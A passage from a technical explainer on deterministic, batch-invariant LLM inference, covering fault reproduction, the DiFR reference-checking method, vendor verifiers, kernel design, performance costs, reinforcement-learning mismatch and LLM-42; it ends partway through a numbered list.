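A large disagreement shows the engineer exactly where in a reply the server departed from the trusted copy. The engineer then replays that request in its original batch and compares intermediate results layer by layer, until one operation receives matching inputs but returns a result outside the tolerance. The engineer can save those inputs and run the operation alone, both on the production chip and on another processor or in fp32. Anthropic's short program for reproducing the Claude bug, for instance, gave correct results on a CPU.

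A minimal reproducer is the smallest program that still shows the fault. The engineer removes one thing at a time and keeps each change only if the fault still occurs. The engineer should leave the batch size and neighbouring operations until last, because faults like Claude's can depend on them. Sometimes the program also has to keep earlier inputs. The tokenizer bug appeared only after an earlier long input, so the tokenizer would have looked correct in a program that called it once.

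Finding a fault can also depend on the timing of requests. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, generate timed sequences of requests and cancellations, run them on vLLM and SGLang, and replay the suspicious ones under controlled conditions. They then look at the first token that differs. They dismiss the case if the original token still has nearly the highest score in the replay, and treat it as a real fault if it scores far lower. Their tool found 15 potential vulnerabilities, and developers have confirmed 10 of them. Some mixed one request's cached data into another's reply.

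They used a model with only half a billion parameters, because faults in serving software often show up even with a weak model. *Testing Processor Contracts in Speculative Decoding Engines* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses much smaller random models. These have vocabularies of 7 to 10 tokens and write at most four tokens, so a program can list every possible output with its exact probability.

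One fault they confirmed was in llama-cpp-python, a Python interface to llama.cpp. A rule that prevents replies from ending before a minimum length was counting proposed tokens that the model had not yet accepted, so a reply could end too early. The team wrote a small fix that passed only the correct tokens to the rule, then collected new samples to check that the difference had gone, which tested their explanation as well as the fix. They call a server "not rejected" if it passes their tests, because no finite set of tests can prove that it is correct.

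### How DiFR checks sampled replies

At temperatures above zero, a healthy server often picks a token that is not the most probable, so a token's low rank is weak evidence of a fault. DiFR (Divergence From Reference) solves this by giving the reference the same random seed as the production server. Karvonen and colleagues developed it for vLLM, which samples with the Gumbel-max method. For each token in the vocabulary, the server draws a random number g, multiplies it by the temperature T, and adds the result to the token's logit z. It then picks the token with the highest total, which gives each token the same probability as softmax sampling.

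With the same seed, the reference draws the same random numbers, so only differences in the logits or in the sampling code can change the choice. If the server returned token t and the reference picks token r, the score is

[z(r) + T × g(r)] − [z(t) + T × g(t)].

The customer-support agent from earlier can illustrate the calculation at T = 1, with invented random numbers.

| Next step | Logit | Random number | Total | Score if the server returned it |
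|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.50 | 0.40 | 2.90 | 0 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.90 | 2.25 | 0.65 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.00 | −0.30 | 0.70 | 2.20 |
| Deny the request | −1.00 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 2.70 |

Without the seed, a checker would see escalating as normal, since it has a probability of 20%. With the seed, the checker can tell that the server should have looked up the order, and that a logit error of 0.1 could not have changed that. If the reference's top-k or top-p limit excludes the returned token, the score is infinite, so the method caps it at a chosen maximum. At temperature zero, sampling uses no random numbers, so the score is the gap between two logits and the check needs no seed.

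This version, Token-DiFR, needs only the text, the seed and the settings. A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares the model's internal values. At a given token, the production server multiplies thousands of these values by a random matrix to get a short list, perhaps eight numbers, which it sends with the reply. The reference applies the same matrix to its own values, and the score is the distance between the two short lists. The matrix approximately preserves distances, so a large change inside the model should still be detectable.

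### What DiFR detected, and how quickly

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,000 chat prompts, with replies of up to 512 tokens. They averaged the scores over groups of tokens and measured how well the averages separated faulty servers from healthy ones while keeping false alarms below 1%. The table shows Token-DiFR's results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. A value of 0.5 means no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

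| Tokens averaged | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit KV cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

The paper's headline result for 4-bit weights, above 0.999 within 300 tokens, covers all false-alarm rates, so the 0.977 here is more useful to an operator. Even at a 1% false-alarm rate, one check an hour would cause about seven false alarms a month.

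Token-DiFR needs this many tokens because a server with 4-bit weights still picks the expected token more than 90% of the time, and those matches don't help detect the change. Activation-DiFR gets information from every token. It separated 4-bit weights almost perfectly with 2 tokens (0.985) and the 8-bit cache with 16 (0.998). But it could not detect the wrong seed or temperature, and it would miss a dropped top token, because these errors affect only the choice of token.

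In the experiment closest to Claude's compiler bug, the server chose 1% of tokens uniformly at random from the top 2 or top 32 candidates. Token-DiFR detected both versions on Llama with modest amounts of text. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score did not reveal the top-2 version, because ordinary variation hid the few bad tokens. Keeping only the most extreme scores and setting the rest to zero perfectly separated the faulty server from the correct one with 10,000 tokens. The experiments did not include a fault as rare as one token in 1,000.

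A simpler score, cross-entropy, averages how improbable each returned token is under the reference model. It needs no seed and detected the temperature change that Token-DiFR missed. But it needs roughly five to ten times as much text to detect some faults, such as quantization, and a dishonest provider can evade it by adjusting the temperature. The researchers recommend monitoring several scores at once, since they all come from the same replay.

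### Where DiFR reaches its limits

The choice of reference affected the results most for Qwen3-30B-A3B. With the same software and type of GPU on both sides, about 99.9% of tokens matched. This fell to 97% when production used an older GPU, and to 95% when it used Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM. The supposedly healthy Hugging Face server had an average score of 0.06, slightly worse than the 0.05 for 4-bit weights.

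Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main baseline because including them made the 8-bit cache hard to detect. The two smaller models barely changed between setups. Leaving the runs out was reasonable, but it means someone has to judge which differences are acceptable before running the statistics. On fixed hardware, batch-invariant kernels would permit an exact comparison and make most of this calibration unnecessary.

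The provider also has to reveal the seed and the sampling method, because two programs can turn the same seed into different random numbers. Checks at temperature zero don't need this information, but they may skip the faulty sampling code, and a dishonest provider could serve a better model for those requests. The researchers outlined an extension to speculative decoding but did not test it. It would require the server to record whether each token was an accepted proposal, a replacement or an extra token.

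### Comparing companies that host the same model

Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models, and some developers now check these vendors. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, released its K2 Vendor Verifier because performance was inconsistent across vendors and customers had no easy way to check it, according to *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*. The test replays a fixed set of prompts and compares each vendor's tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a guide to running the test, gives a similarity of 0.73 as a rough pass mark for deciding when to call a tool. Karvonen and colleagues note that some vendors reached only 61% to 72%.

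The broader Kimi Vendor Verifier came out with Kimi K2.6. It first checks whether the vendor enforces the correct settings, then tests image reading, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that a significant share of the odd scores came from wrong sampling settings. A vLLM contributor tested vLLM with the earlier verifier and found problems, including in the chat template, which turns a conversation into the text the model reads. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends model versions with corrected templates.

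MiniMax, another Chinese developer, offers a similar verifier for its M2 model. EvalScope's *minimax verifier* lists 102 prompts and a pass mark of 0.98 for matching tool calls. If all 102 count, a vendor can fail two and still pass. A vendor with a true failure rate of 4% would pass about 22% of the time, and one with a true rate of 2% would be rejected about a third of the time. These programmes are good at finding broken templates and settings, but too coarse to detect rare token-selection faults.

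*Token Arena* (2026) instead compares a vendor's token probability distributions with those of the developer's own service on 1,024 prompts, and converts the difference to a score out of 100. It labels a score of at least 99.5 "faithful" and one below 95 "quantized or modified".

A low score is not enough to identify the cause. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used DiFR to check five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each at temperature zero. Groq's results were close to the bf16 reference, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit weights it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template and system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference.

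A difference also doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, points out that token comparisons count a wrong space the same as a wrong digit. DiFR can usually detect 4-bit weights in less than a page of text. But in Kaplan's study, an AI judge rated replies from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a seven-point scale, and the average ratings with 4-bit and 16-bit weights were equivalent to within 0.3 points.

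## Making a request's result independent of the batch

An operator who compares a server with a trusted copy must allow for small differences, mainly because a healthy server's results change with the batch. Batch-invariant kernels remove this source of variation.

Operations that handle each number separately, such as multiplying it by a constant, normally give the same result in any batch. Thinking Machines therefore had to replace only the kernels that contain a reduction. On a single chip, these are RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention. The order of additions in a sum may depend on the sum's length but must not depend on the number of requests in the batch.

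### RMSNorm

RMSNorm keeps the numbers inside a model at a manageable size. It divides each token's list of numbers by the list's root mean square and multiplies the results by learned weights:

y(i) = w(i) × x(i) / √((x(1)² + ... + x(n)²) / n)

The sum of squares is the reduction. A fast kernel gives each token's list to one core, which computes the whole sum. If there are more lists than cores, each core handles several in turn, and the order of additions within each list stays the same.

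The problem arises in small batches. With four lists and a hundred cores, giving each list one core would leave 96 idle, so a fast kernel splits each list among several cores and then combines their partial sums, which changes the order of the additions. The batch-invariant kernel keeps one list per core and leaves the other cores idle, but a small batch takes little time anyway. An engineer who needs small batches to run faster could split every list the same way at all batch sizes, though this would make large batches somewhat slower.

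### Matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication results depend on the batch because kernels use split-K for small outputs and change their tensor-core instructions with the number of rows. Thinking Machines prevented both by compiling one kernel configuration without split-K and using it for all shapes. This slows small batches the most.

The resulting kernel was about 20% slower than cuBLAS, Nvidia's standard library, although Thinking Machines had not optimized it for the newest hardware features. Doing without split-K is usually tolerable because the weight matrices are wide, so even a small batch produces an output with many columns, which the kernel can divide among the cores.

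Later work suggests that much of the loss is avoidable. The *DeepSeek-V4* technical report (2026) describes replacing cuBLAS throughout with DeepSeek's own library, DeepGEMM, and dropping split-K in most situations. After further optimization, the new kernels matched or beat ordinary split-K in most major cases.

### Attention

Attention needs two changes, the first of which concerns the KV cache. If a kernel processes cached and new tokens separately, it can group 128 tokens into five blocks instead of four, as in the earlier example. The batch-invariant version writes the new keys and values into the cache before attention starts, so the kernel always reads one continuous list. The thousandth token then gets the same result whether the server computes it during prefill with the other 999 or during decoding with them already in the cache.

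The second change is to split-KV, which divides a long cache among several cores. Split-KV is hard to remove because a single request with a very long text would then leave most of the chip idle. Thinking Machines therefore kept the splits but fixed their size instead of their number.

Suppose the cache holds 1,000 tokens. A kernel that uses four splits gives each core 250 tokens. On a busier server, it might use only two splits of 500. With a fixed split size of 256 tokens, the kernel always makes three splits of 256 and one of 232.

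| Tokens in the cache | Splits the kernel wants | Equal splits | Fixed size of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 250, 250, 250, 250 | 256, 256, 256, 232 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 500, 500 | 256, 256, 256, 232 |
| 900 | 4 | 225, 225, 225, 225 | 256, 256, 256, 132 |

The last row shows why always using four splits would not be enough. If the server generates the 900th token during decoding, four equal splits put the boundaries after tokens 225, 450 and 675. If it later recomputes that token as part of a 1,000-token prefill, the boundaries move to 250, 500 and 750, and the sum changes. With a fixed split size of 256 tokens, the boundaries stay at 256, 512 and 768 in both cases.

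Some servers use a simpler method. SGLang's developers set the number of splits to one for the FlashAttention 3 kernels, according to LMSYS's September 2025 post *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*. This is batch-invariant, but it loses the speedup from splitting on long texts.

DeepSeek uses two decoding kernels that add in the same order. The first gives each sequence to one core. If a chip had 100 cores and the batch had 110 sequences, ten sequences would need a second round, during which 90 cores would be idle. The second kernel therefore splits each leftover sequence across several cores and combines their results in the order the first kernel would have used. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the remaining overhead as negligible but gives no figure.

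### From kernels to a whole server

Even with these kernels, the scheduler can change the result by cutting a prompt in different places. LMSYS gives an example with two prompts of 6,000 tokens, a limit of 8,192 tokens per step and a split size of 2,048. The ordinary scheduler fills the first step with all of the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second. This cuts the second prompt 144 tokens into its second split, at a position that depends on the length of another request's prompt. In deterministic mode, SGLang cuts the second prompt at the last multiple of 2,048 that fits. It processes 2,048 tokens of that prompt and leaves 144 places in the step empty, which keeps the next split whole.

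Sampling above temperature zero also requires repeatable random numbers, because identical logits can still give different tokens if those numbers differ. SGLang uses the Gumbel-max method described earlier and computes the random numbers with a hash, a fixed scrambling function, starting from the request's seed. The same logits and seed therefore always give the same token. The default seed is 42, according to SGLang's current guide, *Deterministic Inference*. Users can get different but repeatable replies to one prompt by sending a different seed with each request.

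A request's result can still depend on the batch when users choose different sampling settings. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested SGLang's deterministic mode with seeded requests that shared a batch with one greedy or top-p request. The seeded replies changed in all 20 cases. They stayed the same when every request used plain temperature sampling, as is common in reinforcement learning. A public server normally receives requests with a mixture of settings, so its operator should test seeded sampling with mixed batches.

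Large models require another reduction because several chips share each calculation. In tensor parallelism, each chip computes part of a sum, and an operation called all-reduce adds the parts and gives every chip the total. Servers normally choose an all-reduce method based on the amount of data, which grows with the batch, and different methods can add the parts in different orders. The deterministic modes always use the same order.

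Mixture-of-experts layers have a similar problem because the server normally looks up their kernel settings in a table based on the number of tokens in the batch. The deterministic modes that Xin and colleagues tested use the same settings for every batch.

Keeping the order of additions constant is not enough for some 8-bit formats. These use one scale for all the numbers entering a multiplication, based on the largest of them, so an unusually large number in one user's request changes how the numbers in every request are rounded. Xin and colleagues note that a batch-invariant server needs either a separate scale for each token or a fixed scale.

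### What vLLM and SGLang support

When SGLang's deterministic mode came out in September 2025, it supported only dense models, which have no experts, on one or two chips. Two chips were easy to support because a + b equals b + a, even after rounding. With more chips, the order of the additions can change the result.

Both programs now cover much more. vLLM's guide to the mode, *Batch Invariance*, still describes it as a beta feature. An earlier version of the guide listed GPUs from Nvidia's H100 generation or newer as a requirement.

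| | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia GPUs from the A100 generation onwards, some AMD Instinct GPUs, Intel GPUs | Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Huawei Ascend |
| Mixture-of-experts models | Tested on DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gpt-oss and others | The guide uses Qwen3-30B-A3B as an example |
| Models split across chips | Fixed-order all-reduce, with one exception | Worked on four H100s in tests by Xin and colleagues |
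| Prefix caching | Passed independent tests on Llama 3.1 8B | Works with most attention kernels, but not FlashInfer's |
| Sampling above temperature zero | Uses the seed in the request | Uses the seed in the request, or 42 |

vLLM also runs in this mode on Huawei's Atlas A2 and A3 chips, according to a separate edition of the guide, but needs an extra library there. The exception in the table concerns all-reduce operations whose size is not a multiple of 16 bytes. In bf16, this happens if the length of the model's internal lists is not a multiple of eight. vLLM may then switch methods as the batch grows. None of the models on its tested list has this problem.

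### Testing the claim

The Thinking Machines experiment described earlier, in which batch-invariant kernels made all 1,000 replies identical, used only one prompt. LMSYS ran a more varied test on Qwen3-8B, with 50 trials for each condition. The first part repeated a prompt at different batch sizes, the second mixed two short prompts and a long one in the same batch, and the third used prefixes of one long text, from 1 to 4,097 tokens, in random batches.

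| Number of different outputs in normal mode | One prompt | Mixed prompts | Beginnings of 1, 511, 2,048 and 4,097 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashInfer | 4 | 3, 3, 2 | 5, 8, 18, 2 |
| FlashAttention 3 | 3 | 3, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 10, 1 |
| Triton | 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 5, 4, 13, 2 |

In deterministic mode, all of these numbers were 1. But two of the 24 results in normal mode were also 1, so the mode needs to pass many different tests before an operator can trust it.

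Comparing text can also miss small changes, because the logits can change without affecting which token ranks highest. Xin and colleagues therefore compared the exact bits of the first 16 log-probabilities while varying the neighbouring requests, the request's position in the batch and how much of its prompt was cached. On Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, each running on four H100s, both deterministic modes passed every test. Ordinary SGLang failed 9 of 26 tests on Llama and 5 on Qwen.

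Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, used a stricter test that compared every logit for the next token instead of just a few log-probabilities. They made 784 comparisons for each model and configuration. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed all of them with each of two sets of attention kernels. SGLang's mode also passed with FlashAttention 3, but with its Triton kernels only 3 of 384 comparisons between prefill and decoding matched, because the two stages use different algorithms.

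All four configurations did much worse on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model.

| Exact matches on Gemma 3 4B | Different batches | Different prompt chunks | Prefill against decoding | Cached prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
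| SGLang, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |

Some of Gemma's layers use sliding-window attention, which reads only the most recent part of the text. Qin and colleagues traced some of the failures to FlashAttention 3, which uses a length limit for the whole batch to decide whether it needs to hide older tokens. That decision also changes how it divides the work, so a long request can alter the result of a short one in the same batch.

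Qin and colleagues do not consider every mismatch a bug, since a server may not need identical results in every situation they tried. Gemma 3 is also missing from vLLM's list of tested models. Still, an operator can't assume the mode works for a model just because the server starts without an error.

Their own engine, Vosti, comes with a machine-checked proof that scheduling and cache reuse don't change the logits, provided the compiler and hardware behave as assumed. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven Llama and Gemma models, but it runs on only one GPU and does not support mixture-of-experts models.

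### What batch invariance costs

Thinking Machines timed 1,000 requests to Qwen3-8B on one GPU, with replies of 90 to 110 tokens. Ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved attention kernel cut this to 42 seconds.

LMSYS then reported an average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang, compared with 61.5% for the 42-second version. The tests used different workloads, so they don't show exactly how much faster SGLang's kernels were. The SGLang test sent 256 requests to Qwen3-8B on one H200, with prompts and replies of 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens each. The 34.35% average covers FlashInfer and FlashAttention 3. Triton slowed down by about 48%, which brings the average for all three to 39%.

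SGLang's deterministic mode gets much of its speed from CUDA graphs, which let the server launch a long series of kernels with one command. In one test on an H100, CUDA graphs raised the mode's throughput with FlashInfer from 442 to 1,246 tokens a second.

The cost can be much higher for large models. The table gives the time relative to the same server in normal mode.

| Server | Model and chips | Measurement | Relative time |
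|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines' vLLM, first version | Qwen3-8B, one GPU | Total time | 2.1 |
| Thinking Machines' vLLM, improved attention | Qwen3-8B, one GPU | Total time | 1.6 |
| SGLang, 2025 | Qwen3-8B, one H200 | Total time | 1.24–1.55 |
| SGLang, 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B, one H100 | Median time per request | 1.39–1.49 |
| SGLang, 2026 | Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, four H100s | Median time per output token | 1.59–6.34 |
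| vLLM 0.26.0 | Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, four H100s | Median time per output token | 2.83–10.3 |

Xin and colleagues made the last three measurements. In the four-GPU tests, they sent requests at up to the highest rate that the normal server could handle. A slower server falls behind at that rate, so requests wait longer and longer. The largest ratios come from runs like this. The calculation itself slowed down less, with one decoding step in SGLang taking between 1.36 and 2 times as long as normal on five multi-GPU deployments. An operator who adds enough servers to prevent queues should therefore see a much smaller slowdown than the worst figures in the table, but has to pay for the extra servers.

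The vLLM figures may already be out of date. Version 0.26.0 turned off vLLM's own fast all-reduce, while the current guide describes a variant that stays on and adds in a fixed order. The current mode can also choose matrix tile sizes according to the batch, which is compatible with batch invariance as long as each sum keeps its order.

*Detent* presents a way to avoid most of the slowdown. Many fast kernels are batch-invariant once their settings are fixed, so the batch affects their results only because the server uses it to choose the kernel and settings. The deterministic modes use one conservative kernel for each operation. Detent instead analyses the code that makes the choice, finds the smallest set of values it needs to fix, and tunes them for the expected traffic. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it fixed three values each for attention, all-reduce and the expert layers.

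On the four-GPU deployments, Detent took between 1.01 and 1.22 times as long per token as the normal server. But this speed depends on predicting the traffic correctly. In the worst case, settings tuned for short chats made the server 4.17 times slower on long documents than settings tuned for those documents, and the median wait for the first token rose from 0.24 to 4.75 seconds. Retuning would restore the speed but might change the replies, which repeat exactly only while the settings stay the same.

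Batch invariance does not make answers more accurate. Xin and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on the 1,319 GSM8K problems at three levels of load. In SGLang's normal mode, changing the load changed the text of 790 solutions and the final answer to 33 problems, while in deterministic mode it changed none. Accuracy was 93.6% in deterministic mode and between 93.7% and 94.0% in normal mode, a difference well within the statistical uncertainty.

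LMSYS recommended its 2025 version mainly for debugging and reproducibility. One drawback, according to *LLM-42*, is that a single request needing determinism can slow a whole batch. In the paper's example, throughput fell by 56%.

### Kernels written by AI

Replacing a kernel can also break a server's batch invariance, and AI agents now write many of the replacements. The usual tests check only that a kernel is fast and that its results are close enough to those of a reference, so a kernel that splits its sums differently at each batch size can pass.

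In an October 2026 paper, Bao and colleagues examined 131 published kernels written by AI agents. Batch invariance was a meaningful requirement for 83 of them, and 19 of those (22.9%) violated it. The attention kernel described earlier, which chose between 2 and 64 splits according to the batch size, is an example from their study.

Their tool, BIEvolve, adds two checks to the loop in which an agent writes a kernel, tests it and tries to improve it.

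1. Before running the kernel, BIEvolve reads its source code and traces where the batch size has an influence. It rejects the kernel if the batch size affects a protected setting, such as the number of splits or the random seed, whether through a calculation or an "if" statement.
2. The agent's usual test then checks that the kernel's results are close enough to the reference.
3. BIEvolve runs the same sample in batches of different sizes and rejects the kernel if a single bit of that sample's result changes.
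4. Only kernels that pass all three checks reach the speed test.

After a rejection, BIEvolve tells the agent which dependency or batch caused it, so the agent can fix the problem in the next round.

The researchers tried this with three agent programs, all using Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and an H100. The pass rates cover kernels that had passed the ordinary correctness test.

| Agent program | Batch-invariant without BIEvolve | Batch-invariant with BIEvolve | Speedup kept |
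|---|---|---|---|
| K-Search | 75.7% | 97.4% | 86.4% |
| Iterative Agent | 48.6% | 89.2% | 87.7% |
| Evolve Agent | 78.4% | 89.2% | 102.0% |
| Overall | 67.6% | 91.9% | 91.8% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of about 37 kernels per program, so Evolve Agent improved by only about four kernels. Its kernels also became slightly faster, probably through luck in the agent's search. Iterative Agent's gain, from about 18 kernels to 33, is much harder to attribute to chance.

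Running a kernel at a few batch sizes is a weak test by itself. In a separate comparison on 200 kernels, it caught only 55% of the known violations, while reading the source code caught 83%. Together they caught 92% and wrongly rejected 2% of the kernels with no known violation. A test at batch sizes of 1, 8 and 16 can't show that a kernel changes its method at 64, but the rule that causes the change may be obvious in the code. Reading the code can miss a choice made inside a library or spread over several files.

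Bao and colleagues tested single kernels, so they did not measure how often the violations would change a reply.

### Results that can still differ

Batch invariance applies to one fixed setup. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical results when the GPU model, the software, the number format and the number of chips sharing the language model stayed the same. Different cards of the same GPU model produced identical results, so manufacturing differences between them did not affect the output.

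*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why different GPU models can produce different results. Libraries such as cuBLAS choose different kernels for different GPU models. Even with the same kernel, the tensor cores in different generations of Nvidia GPUs round intermediate results in different, undocumented ways.

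To avoid both problems, the team built ReproFuse, which replaces the matrix multiplications in a model's linear layers. It fixes the order of every sum and uses ordinary multiply-and-add instructions whose rounding follows a published standard, instead of tensor cores. In seven test multiplications, the results were identical to the last bit on an A100, an L40S and an H100. LayerCast, the fp32 method by Yuan and colleagues, did not give identical results on all three GPUs in any of the seven.

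ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, but it is probably much slower than ordinary bf16 serving on long prompts, where tensor cores help most. It also leaves attention, normalization and sampling unchanged, so it does not guarantee identical replies.

Apparent differences between GPUs can come from the prompt rather than from arithmetic. The chat template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt, so when the team's tests ran past midnight, the GPUs received different prompts. As a result, up to 37.6% of the results appeared to differ because of the hardware.

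Software updates can also change the results, so operators who need to reproduce an old reply exactly have to keep the old software as well as the weights.

Changing the number of chips that share a model also changes how the sums are divided. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) solves this by arranging the additions as a fixed tree. For eight numbers, the tree is

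((a + b) + (c + d)) + ((e + f) + (g + h)).

One chip can do all seven additions in the tree. Two chips can each sum half of the numbers and then add their totals, and four can each start by adding one pair. Each arrangement adds the same numbers in the same order, so the rounding is the same too. The matrix multiplication kernels and the all-reduce operation both have to follow the tree, and the ordinary deterministic modes do not guarantee this.

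Finally, an engine can pass any test of batch invariance and still return wrong results. Qin and colleagues give the extreme example of an engine that sets every logit to zero and always returns the first token in the vocabulary.

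## Choosing between batch-invariant kernels, cheaper methods and no determinism

Most people who chat with a language model never need the same reply twice. In the experiments described earlier, numerical variation changed the text of many replies without consistently lowering accuracy, so removing it would probably not give users better answers. An operator should therefore have a specific use for determinism before accepting its overhead, and the best method depends on that use.

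### Debugging, tests and audits

When an engineer replays a request on an ordinary server and gets a different reply, the cause may be a fault or just a different batch. On a batch-invariant server with an unchanged setup, the batch can't change the reply, so any difference points to a fault. This makes rare faults easier to find. If a healthy server never disagreed with the reference, the operator in the earlier example would need about 3,000 tokens instead of 20,000 to detect a server that drops one top token in 1,000.

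A deterministic mode replaces many of the ordinary kernels, so turning it on may make a bug in one of those kernels disappear. That narrows the search, but an engineer still has to replay the original batch on the original kernels to study the bug.

Software tests benefit in a similar way. The operator can require identical output before and after a scheduler change, because a new scheduler should not change any numbers. A new kernel normally changes the last digits, so the operator needs the paired accuracy tests described earlier.

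Saving the reply is often enough for an audit, because it proves what the user received. Determinism also lets an auditor check that a particular model and settings produced that reply, if the operator has kept the original setup.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the most demanding use, because the engine that samples the attempts and the engine that trains on them have to agree closely, as in the GLM-5 case. In on-policy training, the model being trained should be the same one that generated the attempts. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that training called on-policy often doesn't meet this condition, because the two engines use different kernels, orders of addition and precisions, and so give the same token different probabilities.

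*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measures the gap for each token as

δ = ln(probability in the trainer) − ln(probability in the sampler).

The paper found clear gaps even with identical weights, and in some places the engines disagreed about which token was most likely.

Small gaps can add up, because the probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If δ were 0.001 for every token of a 2,000-token reply, the engines' probabilities for the reply would differ by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If the gaps were random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, they would partly cancel, and the typical factor would be about 1.6.

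Trainers can correct for the mismatch without removing it. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes the usual method, importance sampling, which multiplies each token's effect on the weights by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's. A token with a probability of 30% in the trainer and 20% in the sampler counts 1.5 times as much. A few extreme ratios could dominate the training, so trainers cap them or ignore those tokens. Trainers can also reduce the mismatch by reusing the sampler's choice of experts, as described earlier, or by using fp16 instead of bf16 in both engines.

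These corrections are imperfect because a token's ratio accounts for how likely the sampler was to choose that token given the preceding text, but not for how likely it was to produce that text. Exact agreement between the engines avoids this numerical problem.

It does not remove every difference, though. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several not caused by rounding. Top-p sampling changes the distribution the sampler draws from, so the sampler has to return the probabilities it used. Converting a reply to text and back can produce different tokens, so the engines should exchange token IDs. The sampler may also be running slightly older weights.

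For the trainer and sampler to agree exactly, both need kernels that add numbers in the same order whether a reply is processed all at once, as in the trainer, or generated token by token, as in the sampler. Making the sampler batch-invariant is not enough to ensure this.

### Whether determinism does harm

*Stochastic CHAOS*, a paper from January 2026, argues against running language models deterministically by default. A model defines a probability distribution over many replies. According to the paper, allowing only one reply per prompt hides the model's uncertainty, its alternative lines of reasoning, and abilities that show up only in some attempts. It also makes a model look safer than it is, because a rare dangerous reply may not appear in a single run.

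One of its experiments used four tasks from GLUE, an older set of language tests, in their original wording and in three reworded versions. The researchers divided each model's average accuracy on the reworded questions by its accuracy on the originals, so a ratio of 1 would mean that rewording did not change average accuracy. Claude's ratio was between 0.79 and 0.82 with greedy decoding, and between 0.85 and 0.91 when the researchers sampled ten answers at a temperature of 0.7 and took the most common one.

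This comparison changes both the temperature and the number of answers, so some of the gain may come from voting. More importantly, it does not test repeatable numerics. The paper equates greedy decoding with the determinism that batch-invariant kernels provide, but a server using those kernels can also sample. It could generate ten answers with ten different seeds, take the vote, and reproduce all ten later on the same setup.

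The paper's preferred goal even supports removing numerical variation. That goal is a stable distribution of replies, with variety that comes from the model's uncertainty and not from uncontrolled numerical noise. Rounding is a poor source of variety because it mostly affects near ties and depends on how busy the server is. The paper also accepts deterministic modes for debugging, regression tests and exact on-policy reinforcement learning.

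The paper's warning does apply to a server that reuses one seed. SGLang's deterministic mode reuses one by default, so a safety tester who sends a dangerous prompt a hundred times could get the same refusal a hundred times. The tester should use a different seed for each attempt and record it. The paper also warns that determinism makes a successful attack repeatable. An operator can reduce this risk by choosing the seeds itself and keeping them in its logs.

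### LLM-42: generate first, check afterwards

Batch-invariant kernels must give a request the same result at every batch size. Many ordinary kernels have a weaker property, position invariance, which means that at a fixed batch size, a request's result does not depend on its place in the batch or on the contents of the other requests. Such a kernel may add numbers in one order for a batch of 16 requests and in another for a batch of 17, but it uses the same order for every request within a batch.

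LLM-42 (January 2026) and CoRun (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, *CORUN*, August 2026) use this property to keep most of the fast kernels. LLM-42 handles a request that needs determinism as follows.

1. It processes the prompt without mixing in other requests in an arbitrary way, so the first token is repeatable.
2. It generates the next few dozen tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, in whatever batch is running, but does not send them to the user yet.
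3. The same model then processes these tokens again in one verification pass. This pass always contains the same number of tokens, with dummy tokens added if the reply ends early, so the order of additions never changes.
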